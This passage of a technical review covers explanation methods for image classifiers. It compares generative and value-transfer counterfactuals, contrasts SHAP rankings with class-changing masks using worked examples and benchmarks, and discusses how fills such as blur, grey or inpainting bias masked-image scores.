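In the second stage, the method optimises only the numbers inside the mask in the compressed image, while the classifier and the autoencoder stay fixed. An optional term favours changing few visual traits. On 100 images of zebras and sorrels, adding the mask lowered the rate of class changes from 100 to 99 percent and raised the COUT score from 0.56 to 0.81. COUT measures sparsity from −1 to 1 and is higher when fewer changes achieve the new class. On portraits, the method nearly always changed "smiling" or "young" to its opposite, but in the smaller-format collection RCSB produced more realistic images, with an FID of about 3 compared with 10 for this method.

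The same paper illustrates why FID can mislead. Editing pixels directly under a mask, without the autoencoder, gave the lowest FID in its tests (26.8), but the paper describes these edits as meaningless and full of artefacts, and their COUT was only 0.07. *MaskDiME* (2026) also concentrates on regions that matter to the decision, but it uses a diffusion model without additional training and reports running more than 30 times faster than the method it builds on.

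### Transferring pixel values from diseased scans

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues avoid generative models altogether. Their method uses images that the classifier labels diseased, together with the ReX explanation of each, which it computes once in advance. The explanation can be a sufficient set or a complete explanation, in the senses of the previous section. Given a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method proceeds as follows:

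1. Find the diseased image closest to the scan, measured by the differences between their pixel values.
2. Look up the explanation of that image and list the pixel values it contains, sorted and without duplicates.
3. Choose a location in the healthy scan. By default, this is the median position of the explanation's pixels, but a clinician can choose another.
4. Place a small rectangle there. The paper calls it a mask, though here it marks the pixels that may change.
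5. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and query the classifier.
6. If the class stays the same, move the values further. When the image gets too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
7. When the class changes, smooth the edges of the altered area and return the image. If no rectangle works, return nothing.

The procedure makes at most on the order of the number of rectangles times the number of values on the list in queries. It makes no random choices, so the same scan and stored explanations always give the same result. The printed algorithm applies the smoothing after the last query, so a user should submit the finished image once more to check that it keeps the new class.

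The method transfers a list of brightness or colour values without their arrangement. ReX identifies pixels that are enough for the class "tumor" when they stay in their original positions and the rest of the image is masked, but this does not show that the same values would have that effect in another pattern. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues present every change as traceable to causal evidence. That is true of the values' origin, but only the query in step 5 tests whether they change the class of the new image, as it would for values from any other source.

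The tests covered every image that the classifier labelled negative, including those it labelled wrongly. There were 560 brain MRI slices from patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The tests compared the method with two generative methods. GANterfactual uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to detect generated images. MoPaDi uses a diffusion model. A third alternative pasted the nearest diseased image's explanation into the healthy one. An attempt counted as a success only if the class changed and the new image stayed within a given distance of the original.

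Complete explanations worked best at short distances. They succeeded for 85 percent of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and for 67 percent of the skin photographs at a distance of 0.48. At greater distances on the skin photographs, the GAN, the diffusion model and simple pasting with complete explanations succeeded more often. In the paper's skin examples, pasting replaced the entire lesion, and some of the diffusion model's images looked like a completely different sample.

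The GAN changed the class of most brain scans, but every image it produced exceeded the maximum distance on both pixel-based measures. That maximum was the 99th percentile of distances between pairs of images in the collection, so each altered scan was further from its original than nearly any two scans were from each other. The results leave little doubt that value transfer makes smaller changes than these two generators as tested. However, the test suits value transfer, which starts its search with small changes and stops at the first success, while the generative methods ran with their default training settings and also aimed for realistic images.

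Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues point out that their method depends on a varied set of diseased images, since it has little to transfer for tumour types that are rare in the set. They alter scans to audit the classifier and do not claim that the results look like real disease. If a small, medically meaningless patch is enough to make the classifier output "tumor", they want the clinician to see it. They leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

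### Whether a generator informs or interferes

The main argument for generators is that a class change has to be understandable. Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) attribute the adoption of generators to the need for meaningful changes, such as adding a smile to a face while keeping the background, pose and identity the same. A grey patch or a slightly brightened rectangle can change a label without suggesting any feature a person could name. When RCSB altered a photograph of lemons, it painted changes that made the fruit look like oranges, so a reader can see what the classifier accepted as an orange.

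Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that using a generator to change the image explains one black box with another. The new image may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of a normal image, or flaws in the optimisation, and the reader cannot tell which. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a diffusion model that adds a bus-like blob to a street scene. When the label changes, a reader naturally concludes that buses matter to the classifier, although it may have responded to another change in the pixels.

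Realism does not always protect against adversarial examples either. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding their generator for staying close to the original image led it to add invisible noise that changed the class. They solved this by making distances between images follow distances in the classifier's feature space. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between two classes in that space as a mirror and moves the original image's features straight towards their reflection, crossing the boundary halfway. A generator can then draw an image for any point along the way. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise methods that rely on outside encoders and generators for ignoring the classifier's boundaries. Mirror-CFE does use the boundary to choose the point, but the image still comes from a generator trained to produce images that a second network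 recognises as realistic.

One way to test for interference is to keep the classifier and change the generator. Sobieski and colleagues combined their steering method with three other diffusion-based inpainting methods. All three changed the class in at least 96 percent of cases, so the class change hardly depended on the generator, but their images were much less realistic than RCSB's. They do not report whether the different generators painted the same features, and a reader would need to know this before attributing a feature to the classifier.

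Spanos and colleagues kept the generator fixed and varied the classifier. They used an unmodified diffusion model to add, remove or replace whole objects in driving scenes, one at a time, until the label changed from "stop" to "move" or the reverse. In one scene, the first edit removed a car that was blocking the way. Both people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also read images, switched to "move" after that edit. DenseNet, a convolutional network, needed six edits, by which point the pavement and a building had disappeared and a halo had appeared. Across the scenes in a small survey, DenseNet needed an average of 5.2 edits where people needed 2.2, and Claude needed 2.2 where people needed 1.3.

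Spanos and colleagues conclude that DenseNet does not classify by the concepts people use. The first edit gave both models the same image, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the classifier matters. But it is unclear whether DenseNet's label finally changed because of the missing building, which was an intended edit, or the halo, which was not. The generator's errors accumulate with each edit, so they are most likely to confuse the explanation for classifiers whose labels are hardest to change.

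When the classifier labels an altered image "bulbul", that is a fact about the classifier, whichever program altered the image, so the objection to generators does not affect the class change itself. The generator does influence which of the many possible class-changing images the reader sees. If it never produces a hospital's watermark, for example, its images will not reveal that a classifier relies on one. Value transfer also influences which images the reader sees, through its reference images, rectangles and list of values, but a person can inspect these more easily than the parameters of a diffusion model.

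Readers can check a generated explanation by undoing parts of it. They can divide the original and altered images into the same segments, restore the original segments one at a time or in combination, and query the classifier each time. CLEAR Image similarly swaps segments between a diseased X-ray and its generated healthy version. If the label stays "bulbul" after the original branch and caption are restored, those changes were unnecessary. If restoring the original head brings back "jay", the new head was needed, given the other changes that remain. This check can't reveal features that the generator never produced, and it can't separate the shape of a new beak from its colour when both lie in the same segment.

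## Where a class change and a SHAP ranking disagree

One can test a SHAP ranking by masking a segment and querying the classifier again. The ranking does badly on the three-segment cat image. SHAP ranks C last, at 0.20 compared with 0.23 each for A and B, but C is the only segment that changes the class when masked alone.

Subtracting the amounts from the score is also misleading. Subtraction would give 0.45 after masking A, which would change the class, but the score stays at 0.68.

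| Masked segments | Score expected by subtraction | Actual score | Actual class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.68 | cat |
| B | 0.45 | 0.68 | cat |
| C | 0.48 | 0.48 | not cat |
| A and B | 0.22 | 0.22 | not cat |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.48 | not cat |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.48 | not cat |

Subtracting SHAP values predicts the score exactly when the mask covers C alone or A and B together, but the prediction is 0.23 too low whenever the mask covers only one of A and B. A's SHAP value is the average of the 0.46 it adds when B is hidden and the 0 it adds when B is visible. B is visible in the original photograph, so masking A alone would not change the score. The average hides this, so the reader can't see that B compensates when A is masked.

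Part of the disagreement arises because SHAP was applied to the classifier's score, while the counterfactual explained its predicted class. Shapley values can divide any function of the visible segments, including one that equals 1 when the classifier predicts "cat" and 0 otherwise. Revealing C switches that function from 0 to 1 in four of the six orders, and revealing A or B does so in one order each. C therefore gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, so C ranks first. Using the class instead of the score corrects the ranking for the cat image, but it does not work in general.

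### Weights that leave the decision open

Vermeire and Martens object that importance rankings have no natural cutoff, concern only one class, and hide how segments depend on each other. On the cat image, the SHAP values suggest that masking the top segment would be enough to change the class, but masking it alone does not change the class, while masking the top two does.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues turn the charge about dependence into a general argument. As Ramon and colleagues summarise it, a high SHAP weight is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to belong to a counterfactual explanation. The argument uses three invented decision rules. Each rule computes a score from three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and gives a positive decision if the score is at least 1. Each feature equals 1 in the case to be explained and 0 when removed.

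The first rule has the score

x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃,

which is 22 when all three features are present. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. Feature 3 has the largest, but it never affects the decision. It adds to the score only if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. A large weight is therefore not sufficient.

Explaining the decision instead of the score solves this problem, since feature 3 then gets zero. But the same three weights also fit two quite different rules:

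| Score | Shapley values for the decision | Irreducible sets that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | features 1 and 2 together |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | feature 1; feature 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | feature 1; feature 2; feature 3 |

Reversing the decision requires removing both feature 1 and feature 2 under the first rule, but only one of them under the second. Under the third, feature 3 has a weight of zero, yet removing it alone reverses the decision, because the score falls to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The weight is zero because revealing the feature makes the decision positive in two orders and negative in two others, which cancel out. So a feature does not need a large weight to reverse a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that a single set of weights merges several possible explanations into one, and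 they ask why an average over orderings should matter to someone trying to understand a decision.

Similar patterns appeared in real data, although the data were not images. One case study used 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club and a simulated system that refused applicants whose estimated probability of default exceeded 23 percent. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals examined. It ranked the same features as most important for two of these applicants, but one had six counterfactual explanations and the other had fifteen, with only one in common. When the second applicant's explanation was limited to loan amount and income, SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have been enough to get the loan. With the threshold lowered by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

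This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. The default model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, and "removing" a feature meant resetting it to its average. Each feature's SHAP value for the log odds is therefore exactly the amount that resetting it would subtract. A reader who knew these values and the distance to the threshold could find every counterfactual by addition, at either threshold. Fernández-Loría and colleagues lost this information by applying SHAP to the yes-or-no decision instead of the log odds. Using the log odds would not be enough for image classifiers, because the effect of masking one segment usually depends on which others are masked.

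In another case study, a veterans' charity had to decide which households to ask for donations. One model predicted the probability of a donation and another its size, and the system selected the 5 percent of households with the highest product of the two. The average size of past gifts appeared in all six counterfactual explanations for one household, even though its SHAP value in the model of donation size was negative. Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute this to the cancelling shown by their third rule. But the counterfactuals explain the combined decision, while the SHAP values explain only the predicted donation size, so some of the mismatch may come from the probability model.

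### A benchmark on 200 photographs

The 2022 version of Vermeire and Martens's image benchmark measured how often the two kinds of explanation disagree on photographs. It used 200 ImageNet images, ten from each of 20 classes, and the MobileNet V2 network. SEDC, LIME, SHAP and occlusion all received the same segments. Occlusion ranks segments by how far the score falls when each is masked alone. For LIME, SHAP and occlusion, the explanation was the top-ranked segments, as many as SEDC had needed for the same image. LIME and SHAP used 1,000 masked images per explanation, and each method explained every image ten times.

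| Method | Explanations that changed the class | The same, for explanations of two or more segments | Stability over ten runs | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.57 |
| SHAP | 44.75% | 34.49% | 53.01% | 33.45 |
| Occlusion | 35.50% | 15.75% | 100% | 1.85 |
| LIME | 29.10% | 25.67% | 61.13% | 27.38 |

Masking SHAP's top segments thus usually left the class unchanged. SHAP's explanations also varied between runs. Vermeire and Martens ran SHAP three times on the same 37 segments of the chihuahua photograph and displayed the top two segments from each run. The first explanation highlighted the nose, the second included part of an eye, and the third shifted towards the forehead. Each run alone would give a different idea of what makes the classifier output "chihuahua".

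SHAP did better than the other two rankings, however, and its advantage over occlusion was greatest when the explanation needed several segments. Occlusion masks each segment while all the others are visible, so it gives a segment no credit if another can take its place. SHAP also tests the segment with that other one hidden, so its averaging helps to identify A and B as a pair worth masking together, even though it misleads a reader about A alone.

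### How much the benchmark counts against SHAP

The benchmark evaluates every method by SEDC's objective, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage. SEDC stops only when the class changes, so its 100 percent is guaranteed as long as it finishes, whereas SHAP was designed to divide a score. The 44.75 percent figure is still a useful warning for users who look at the top two segments and assume that the classifier would have predicted a different class without them.

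Limiting each ranking to the number of segments in SEDC's answer also makes the test stricter. On the cat image SEDC needs one segment, so SHAP could mask only A or B, which would not change the class. With a second segment SHAP would mask both and reach a valid counterfactual, but the benchmark still counts its ranking as a failure.

The stability measure is also strict. It divides the number of segments that appear in all ten explanations by the number of different segments that appear in at least one. If nine runs give the same two segments and the tenth replaces one of them, only one of the three segments appears in every run, and stability drops from 100 to 33 percent. A stability of 53 percent is therefore compatible with runs that mostly agree.

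SHAP also becomes more stable with more samples. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues did their study, the SHAP software used 2,048 samples plus two per feature by default, or 2,122 for the chihuahua's 37 segments. The benchmark used less than half of that. An example in their study shows that even the default can be too low. They trained a model to predict from people's Facebook Likes whether they were over 50, so that a fictitious firm could advertise to the most likely 1 percent. One person in that group was a 34-year-old who had liked 64 pages. In five runs of SHAP with 4,100 samples each, only the page for Paul McCartney was in the top three every time. With eight times as many samples, the top three were the same in every run, but each run took 21 seconds instead of 3, compared with a tenth of a second for a counterfactual search.

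Some of this instability doesn't matter, because small errors will change the order of features that are almost equally important without making the explanation much worse. The weights in the five lists lay between about 0.13 and 0.18, and removing any one of at least five pages, including those for Paul McCartney and Elvis Presley, would have reversed the decision. The three chihuahua explanations are more worrying because the nose, the eye and the forehead suggest different reasons for the label.

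Partition SHAP does not sample randomly, so repeated runs with the same settings give the same attributions. But these are still averages, and they can hide the fact that one segment would preserve the predicted class if another were masked.

One objection to SHAP rankings is that they concern only one class. Applying SHAP to the difference between two class scores would probably help with the chihuahua example. It does not help with the cat image, where there are only two classes and segment C still ranks last.

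### Measuring redundancy

SHAP can expose the backup if it reports interactions between segments as well as their separate amounts. The interaction between A and B, given that the segments in S are also visible, is

v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S).

The calculation compares the two segments' joint contribution with the sum of their separate contributions. With C hidden, the result is 0.48 − 0.48 − 0.48 + 0.02 = −0.46. With C visible, it is also 0.68 − 0.68 − 0.68 + 0.22 = −0.46. A negative result means that the segments' contributions overlap, and a positive one means that the segments contribute more together than separately. An interaction index averages these results over the possible selections S.

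Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use a related decomposition, known in game theory as Harsanyi dividends. Writing V(T) for the score with the segments in T visible minus the baseline, the dividend of a set u is

φᵤ = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |T|) · V(T),

where the sum covers every subset T of u. The cat image has only four dividends that are not zero: 0.46 for A, 0.46 for B, 0.20 for C and −0.46 for A and B together. To find the score for any selection, add the baseline and all the dividends whose segments are visible. With A masked, for instance, the score is 0.02 + 0.46 + 0.20 = 0.68, as in the table. The Shapley formula gives each segment an equal share of every dividend it belongs to, so A gets 0.46 − 0.23 = 0.23. The missing information was in that −0.46, which the ordinary SHAP amounts had already absorbed.

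An interaction index also distinguishes the first two of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' rules, which had identical weights. For the decision, the interaction of features 1 and 2 is −1 when either is enough and +1 when both are necessary. In the third rule, it is −2 with feature 3 absent and +1 with it present. The index averages these to −0.5, which describes neither case, so the original problem returns for pairs. Reporting every dividend would avoid this, but 37 segments have 666 pairs and 7,770 triples, and a reader could not do much with a list that long. For a quick check on one photograph, it may be enough to calculate each pair's interaction with everything else visible. This requires the 703 images with one or two segments masked, which would also reveal every counterfactual of up to two segments.

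### What a counterfactual leaves out

The counterfactual C omits what A and B contribute to the score, and it does not show how close the masked image's score is to the threshold. Masking C leaves a score of 0.48, just under the threshold, and masking A and B leaves 0.22, but the two sets count equally as counterfactuals because masking either one changes the class.

Evidence counterfactuals leave out evidence against the class. Suppose the cat image had a fourth segment, D, that lowered the score of the whole image from 0.68 to 0.53, and that D never raised the score of any selection or lowered it by more than 0.15. The evidence counterfactuals would still be C, and A with B, although D had nearly changed the class. SHAP would give D a negative amount. A developer who wanted to know why the classifier was so unsure about this cat would learn more from that amount than from either counterfactual.

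A single decision can also have many counterfactual explanations. The refused loan above had fifteen, whereas SHAP has one correct answer for a given score and fill. To choose among explanations for the Facebook model, Fernández-Loría and colleagues made the search favour popular pages, which people are more likely to recognise. For one user, this changed the first explanation from two obscure pages to four well-known ones: "Pink Floyd", "Dancing With The Stars", "The Ellen DeGeneres Show" and "American Idol".

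### Masking segments in SHAP order

Several researchers have combined the two methods because each supplies something the other lacks. SHAP-C, one of two hybrids that Ramon and colleagues compared with SEDC, removes features in order of their SHAP values until the class changes. If only features with negative values remain before then, it stops without a counterfactual. The class change determines how many features to show.

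Applied to segments instead of features, SHAP-C would first mask A in the cat image, which leaves the score at 0.68, and then B as well, which lowers it to 0.22. It would return A and B, which is irreducible but has one more segment than the alternative, C alone. With the threshold lowered to 0.3, the same steps give the only correct answer, which SEDC missed, because the redundant segments A and B have the highest SHAP values.

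SHAP-C can also make the opposite mistake and return a feature that does not affect the decision. Under the first of the three invented rules, it starts by removing feature 3, which has the largest weight for the score, and the decision does not change. It then has to remove features 1 and 2 to change the decision, and it returns all three. Restoring each feature in turn and querying the model again would show that feature 3 is unnecessary. Ramon and colleagues note that their hybrids do not guarantee a minimal answer.

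SHAP-C has the same sampling problems as SHAP. On a fraud-detection dataset, it explained only 75 percent of the nonlinear model's decisions, because every estimated SHAP value was zero for the rest. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 7,000 raised the share to as much as 100 percent.

SHAP-C may not save time on photographs with a few dozen segments. If SEDC never goes back to a smaller set of segments, it can mask all 37 segments of the chihuahua photograph with 703 queries. In the benchmark, SHAP used 1,000 queries to rank the segments before SHAP-C masked any of them. SHAP-C makes more sense when a SHAP explanation is already available, or when SEDC keeps going back because evidence for the class is scattered over the picture.

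### Dividing up a counterfactual change

Shapley values can also explain a counterfactual image that another method has produced. Let x⁰ be the original image and x¹ the counterfactual, and let xˢ be the image that takes the parts in S from x¹ and everything else from x⁰. If g is the class score, then

V(S) = g(xˢ) − g(x⁰)

is the effect of making only the changes in S. The Shapley values of V add up to g(x¹) − g(x⁰), the whole difference between the two images. This replaces the artificial baseline of a fully masked image with one that the reader can see and compare with the original.

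If the counterfactual masks A and B, for example, the cat score falls by 0.46 and each change gets −0.23. The dividends are more informative because they show that the score falls only when both are masked. They are zero for masking A or B alone and −0.46 for masking both.

Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, applied the idea to attributes of a face instead of regions. They trained a classifier to predict whether the annotators of a portrait collection had labelled a person "attractive". A second network learned to adjust the input of an image generator so that a generated face gained or lost any selection of five attributes: youth, heavy makeup, blond hair, baldness and maleness. Five attributes give only 32 selections. For one face, they increased baldness and maleness and reduced the other three, and the "attractive"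 score fell from 0.73 to 0.12. The Shapley values were −0.34 for baldness, −0.28 for reduced youth, −0.03 for less blond hair, −0.02 for less makeup and +0.07 for maleness. Baldness and age accounted for nearly all of the fall, which the pair of portraits alone would not have shown.

These amounts are accurate only to the extent that each edit changes a single attribute. If the generator also makes a person look older when it removes hair, the amount for baldness will include some of the effect of age. Lahiri and colleagues recognise the problem of correlated attributes and suggest adding a causal model to deal with it.

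Belahcen and Mussard object to the Shapley value's equal sharing of interactions. Suppose a score contains the term x₁x₂², and both features move from 0 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each feature half of the increase. Belahcen and Mussard instead divide each feature's move into many small steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the shares of the steps that belong to the same feature. As the steps become smaller, the shares approach 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂, because the squared feature contributes faster along the way. This refinement suits gradual changes such as brightness. A segment that is either visible or masked has no steps in between, so the method gives the ordinary Shapley value.

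A test on handwritten digits shows that a Shapley ranking can find a class change quickly when it describes the right change. The test used one image of a 1 and one of a 7 that differed noticeably in 109 pixels, and changed the pixels of the 1 to those of the 7 in different orders.

| Order of changes | Pixels needed for a "7" score of 0.5 | Pixels needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Belahcen and Mussard's values | 4 | 6 |
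| Ordinary Shapley values | 5 | 6 |
| Largest difference in brightness first | 14 | 21 |

Both Shapley rankings were far better than ranking by brightness. The number of pixels they needed to change the class differed by only one, on one pair of images, which is no reason to prefer the more complicated version. On credit data, the two sets of values ranked the features differently in 17 of 138 cases. Changing four or five pixels is also barely visible, so an efficient pixel ranking can produce adversarial examples.

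### Choosing which region to replace

SHAP-like scores can also guide a search that adds new content. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) use them to explain misclassifications by finding a change that produces the correct class. Like Goyal and colleagues' method, theirs copies cells of the network's internal feature grid from other photographs. It scores each cell by how much the prediction falls when the features around that cell are weakened, then replaces the highest-scoring cell with one from a set of 20 correctly classified images. It considers only replacement cells that contributed strongly to their own image's class, and chooses among them by balancing similarity to the old cell against the score for the correct class. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process until the network gives the correct label, for at most 100 rounds.

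In one example, the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner (genus Geococcyx). Zhang and colleagues compared the features before and after the replacements and concluded that the bird's head led to the wrong label, while the area around its feet most supported the right one. An ordinary importance map for either class might have covered the whole bird. Zhang and colleagues' method took an average of 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for Goyal and colleagues' search.

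Zhang and colleagues describe the cell scores as approximate Shapley values, but the approximation keeps only one term of the formula, the effect of weakening a cell while all the others are intact. On the cat image, the equivalent scores would be zero for A, zero for B and 0.20 for C. The method would therefore begin with C, as SEDC does, and would share SEDC's difficulty with redundant features. Recalculating the scores after each replacement helps, since a feature's score can rise once its duplicate has been replaced, but the first-round scores don't favour replacing either one.

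## How the choice of segments and of filling changes the answer

SEDC and SHAP use the masked scores differently, but both depend on v(S) being the score the classifier would give if the segments in S were its only evidence. No fill guarantees this, because the pixels that replace a masked segment may keep part of the hidden evidence or add evidence of their own. Either error changes v(S), and with it the Shapley values, the evidence counterfactuals and the sufficient sets.

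### What each fill leaves in and adds

The simplest fill is black, which sets the pixel values to zero, but it hides very little in a dark photograph. A masked segment of a black cat at night looks much as it did before, so the score hardly changes even if the classifier relied on that segment. Any fixed colour has this weakness in images that already contain a lot of it. A mean colour is less extreme. The mean of the whole image gives a flat patch unrelated to the hidden part, whereas the mean of the segment would keep, say, the orange of a tiger. Random noise removes both colour and texture but adds speckle that photographs seldom contain.

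Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which destroys fine texture but keeps large shapes and colours. Hinns and Martens (2024) point out in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* that blurring snow or still water may change almost nothing, while blurring fur can change a great deal. A search that blurs segments will therefore tend to find textured ones and may miss smooth ones that matter just as much. Hinns and Martens also doubt that blurring a watermark hides it.

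Inpainting fills a masked segment with content that suits its surroundings. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen compared it with three other fills on 1,000 bird photographs. They outlined each bird with a segmentation program, filled the area inside the outline, and classified the result with the Inception-v3 network.

| Fill | What may survive | What it adds | Birds still classified correctly |
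|---|---|---|---|
| none | everything | nothing | 92.3% |
| blur | overall shape and colour | soft edges | 26.4% |
| grey | the outline | a flat patch | 13.3% |
| inpainting | whatever the surroundings imply | invented scenery | 8.9% |
| random noise | the outline | speckle | 4.4% |

Some of the correct answers may come from the bird's habitat, which none of the fills changed, so the differences between fills are more informative than the percentages. Blur clearly left the most evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen say that both blurred and greyed birds remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but their figures support this only for blur. Noise removed even more evidence than inpainting, but the resulting images looked much less natural.

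Blurring an entire image can leave evidence of its class. Across 2,000 photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen found that fully blurred images still had an average class score of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing among a thousand classes. With a blurred fill, the score of the fully blurred image is SHAP's baseline v(∅), so an average of 0.32 would not be assigned to any segment.

A flat fill removes the inside of a segment but can leave its outline. If the segment follows the edge of a bird exactly, masking it leaves a grey silhouette of the bird. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class of the object behind it. More accurate segments make the problem worse, because their outlines match the object more closely.

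Vermeire and Martens tested four fills (blur, inpainting, mean colour and random) with each of three ways of drawing segments. Two of these, quickshift and SLIC, group pixels by colour and position, and the third cuts the image into equal squares. They judged all twelve combinations by eye on one photograph of a chihuahua. Quickshift gave separate segments for the tongue, forehead, nose, muzzle and each ear. Some SLIC segments mixed dog with background, and the squares matched the parts of the dog least well. The mean and random fills changed the picture drastically, whereas blur and inpainting changed it subtly. Vermeire and Martens therefore chose quickshift and blur for their experiments.

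They explain that a number such as the explanation's area would not show how clear the explanation is to a reader. That is a fair reason to look at the pictures, but doing so cannot show how much evidence a fill has removed. They preferred blur partly because a counterfactual should change the image as little as possible, but a fill that changes little may also hide little, as the bird test shows. The chihuahua result seems robust. The explanations also included the nose with other segmentations and fills, so the flat colour in the first version cannot be the only reason for it.

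### When the classifier responds to the mask

A fill can also push the classifier towards a class unrelated to the photograph. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. They covered ImageNet photographs with more and more black 16-by-16-pixel squares and recorded the labels from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The labels changed quickly even when the squares covered the least important regions first, and they mostly had little to do with the picture once a quarter of it was hidden.

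The arrangement of the squares contributes to this. Balasubramanian and Feizi found, to their surprise, that hiding squares at random lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most important regions first. Randomly hidden squares are scattered and look like a maze, while important regions tend to lie together. LIME's grey segments have a similar effect. Agarwal and Nguyen collected 100,000 images that LIME had masked while explaining 200 photographs, and the classifier labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom.

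Filling segments with grey can mislead readers about what a classifier relies on. The classifier gave one photograph a score of 0.832 for "freight car". Greying out part of the car lowered the score to 0.391, and greying out background segments, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Inpainting the same background segments instead gave a score of 0.898, so the drop to 0.003 does not show that the classifier relied on the background more than on the car.

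Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects explanations. They ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random selections of regions would. In a second test, they masked the regions that LIME ranked highest for one of three networks: ResNet-50 itself, a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, or a different kind of network. They also masked regions chosen at random. All four choices changed the original ResNet-50's label at about the same rate.

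The second result affects the benchmark that masked SHAP's top segments. Its classifier, MobileNet V2, is also convolutional. The benchmark had no randomly chosen segments for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the class changes came from losing the evidence the classifier relied on and how many from the blur. Blurred segments probably disturb a classifier less than scattered black squares, but the benchmark's figures don't measure how much less.

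Chockler and colleagues consider a partly masked photograph a valid image because masking one part leaves the other pixels unchanged. But the classifier scores the whole image, so the mask can change how much those pixels contribute to the score.

The bias affects the two methods differently. The Shapley formula gives every number of visible segments the same total weight, so about three quarters of each segment's value comes from images with more than a quarter of the segments masked. SEDC usually masks fewer segments, but it stops as soon as any other class scores highest, including one that the mask happens to resemble. Chang and colleagues similarly found that searching for the smallest region to remove produced more artefacts than searching for the smallest region to keep. They suspect this is because a removal can succeed by raising the score of any of the other 999 classes. SEDC-T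 is less prone to this because it needs one particular class to score highest.

### Removing evidence without a fill

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because the hidden parts need no filling. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The network can process the image without the hidden patches' tokens. A convolutional network cannot skip patches this way because its filters slide over a complete grid. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from a small transformer, it kept its original label for much longer than ResNet-50 did, and its new labels were usually related to the old ones. With parts of a flatworm removed, for example, the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling".

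Balasubramanian and Feizi's main comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, and both probably matter. They report earlier work finding that transformers can keep up to 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 80 percent of the image blacked out at random, so transformers tolerate black patches too. LIME's explanations of the transformer were perfectly consistent across fill colours only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so the masking test is better evidence. In that test, masking guided by the transformer's own explanation changed its label faster than masking guided by the other three, as it should if the explanation is useful. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping tokens for the same reason.

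For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which keeps track of the hidden area inside the network:

1. Mask the image and extend the visible part slightly into the hidden area, giving each new cell the average of its visible neighbours. The border only has to be as wide as the layer's filter.
2. Apply the layer. Mark an output cell as visible if its filter touched any visible input.
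3. Erase the cells that remain hidden, and repeat both steps for the next layer.
4. When the network averages over the whole grid near the end, average over the visible cells only.

With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70 percent accuracy when up to half of the image was removed in small squares. The border still counts as a fill, but it is thin and has no sharp edges.

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, after which its label changed much less readily and LIME's explanations did better than random ones. However, the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the one in use. Token dropping only works on whole patches, and all three remedies require access to the classifier, so someone who can only submit images still has to choose a fill.

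### Two imperfect fills on the cat image

The three-segment cat image shows how a fill's errors affect an explanation. Suppose a blur leaves half of C's evidence in place, so a masked C still adds 0.10 to the cat score. Or suppose black patches confuse the classifier, so the score drops by an extra 0.20, though never below 0, whenever at least one segment is masked. The original score is 0.68 in every case.

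| Fill | Baseline v(∅) | Shapley values of A, B, C | Evidence counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| original example | 0.02 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.20 | C; A with B |
| blur that leaves half of C | 0.12 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.10 | A with B |
| black that confuses the classifier | 0.00 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.21 | A; B; C |

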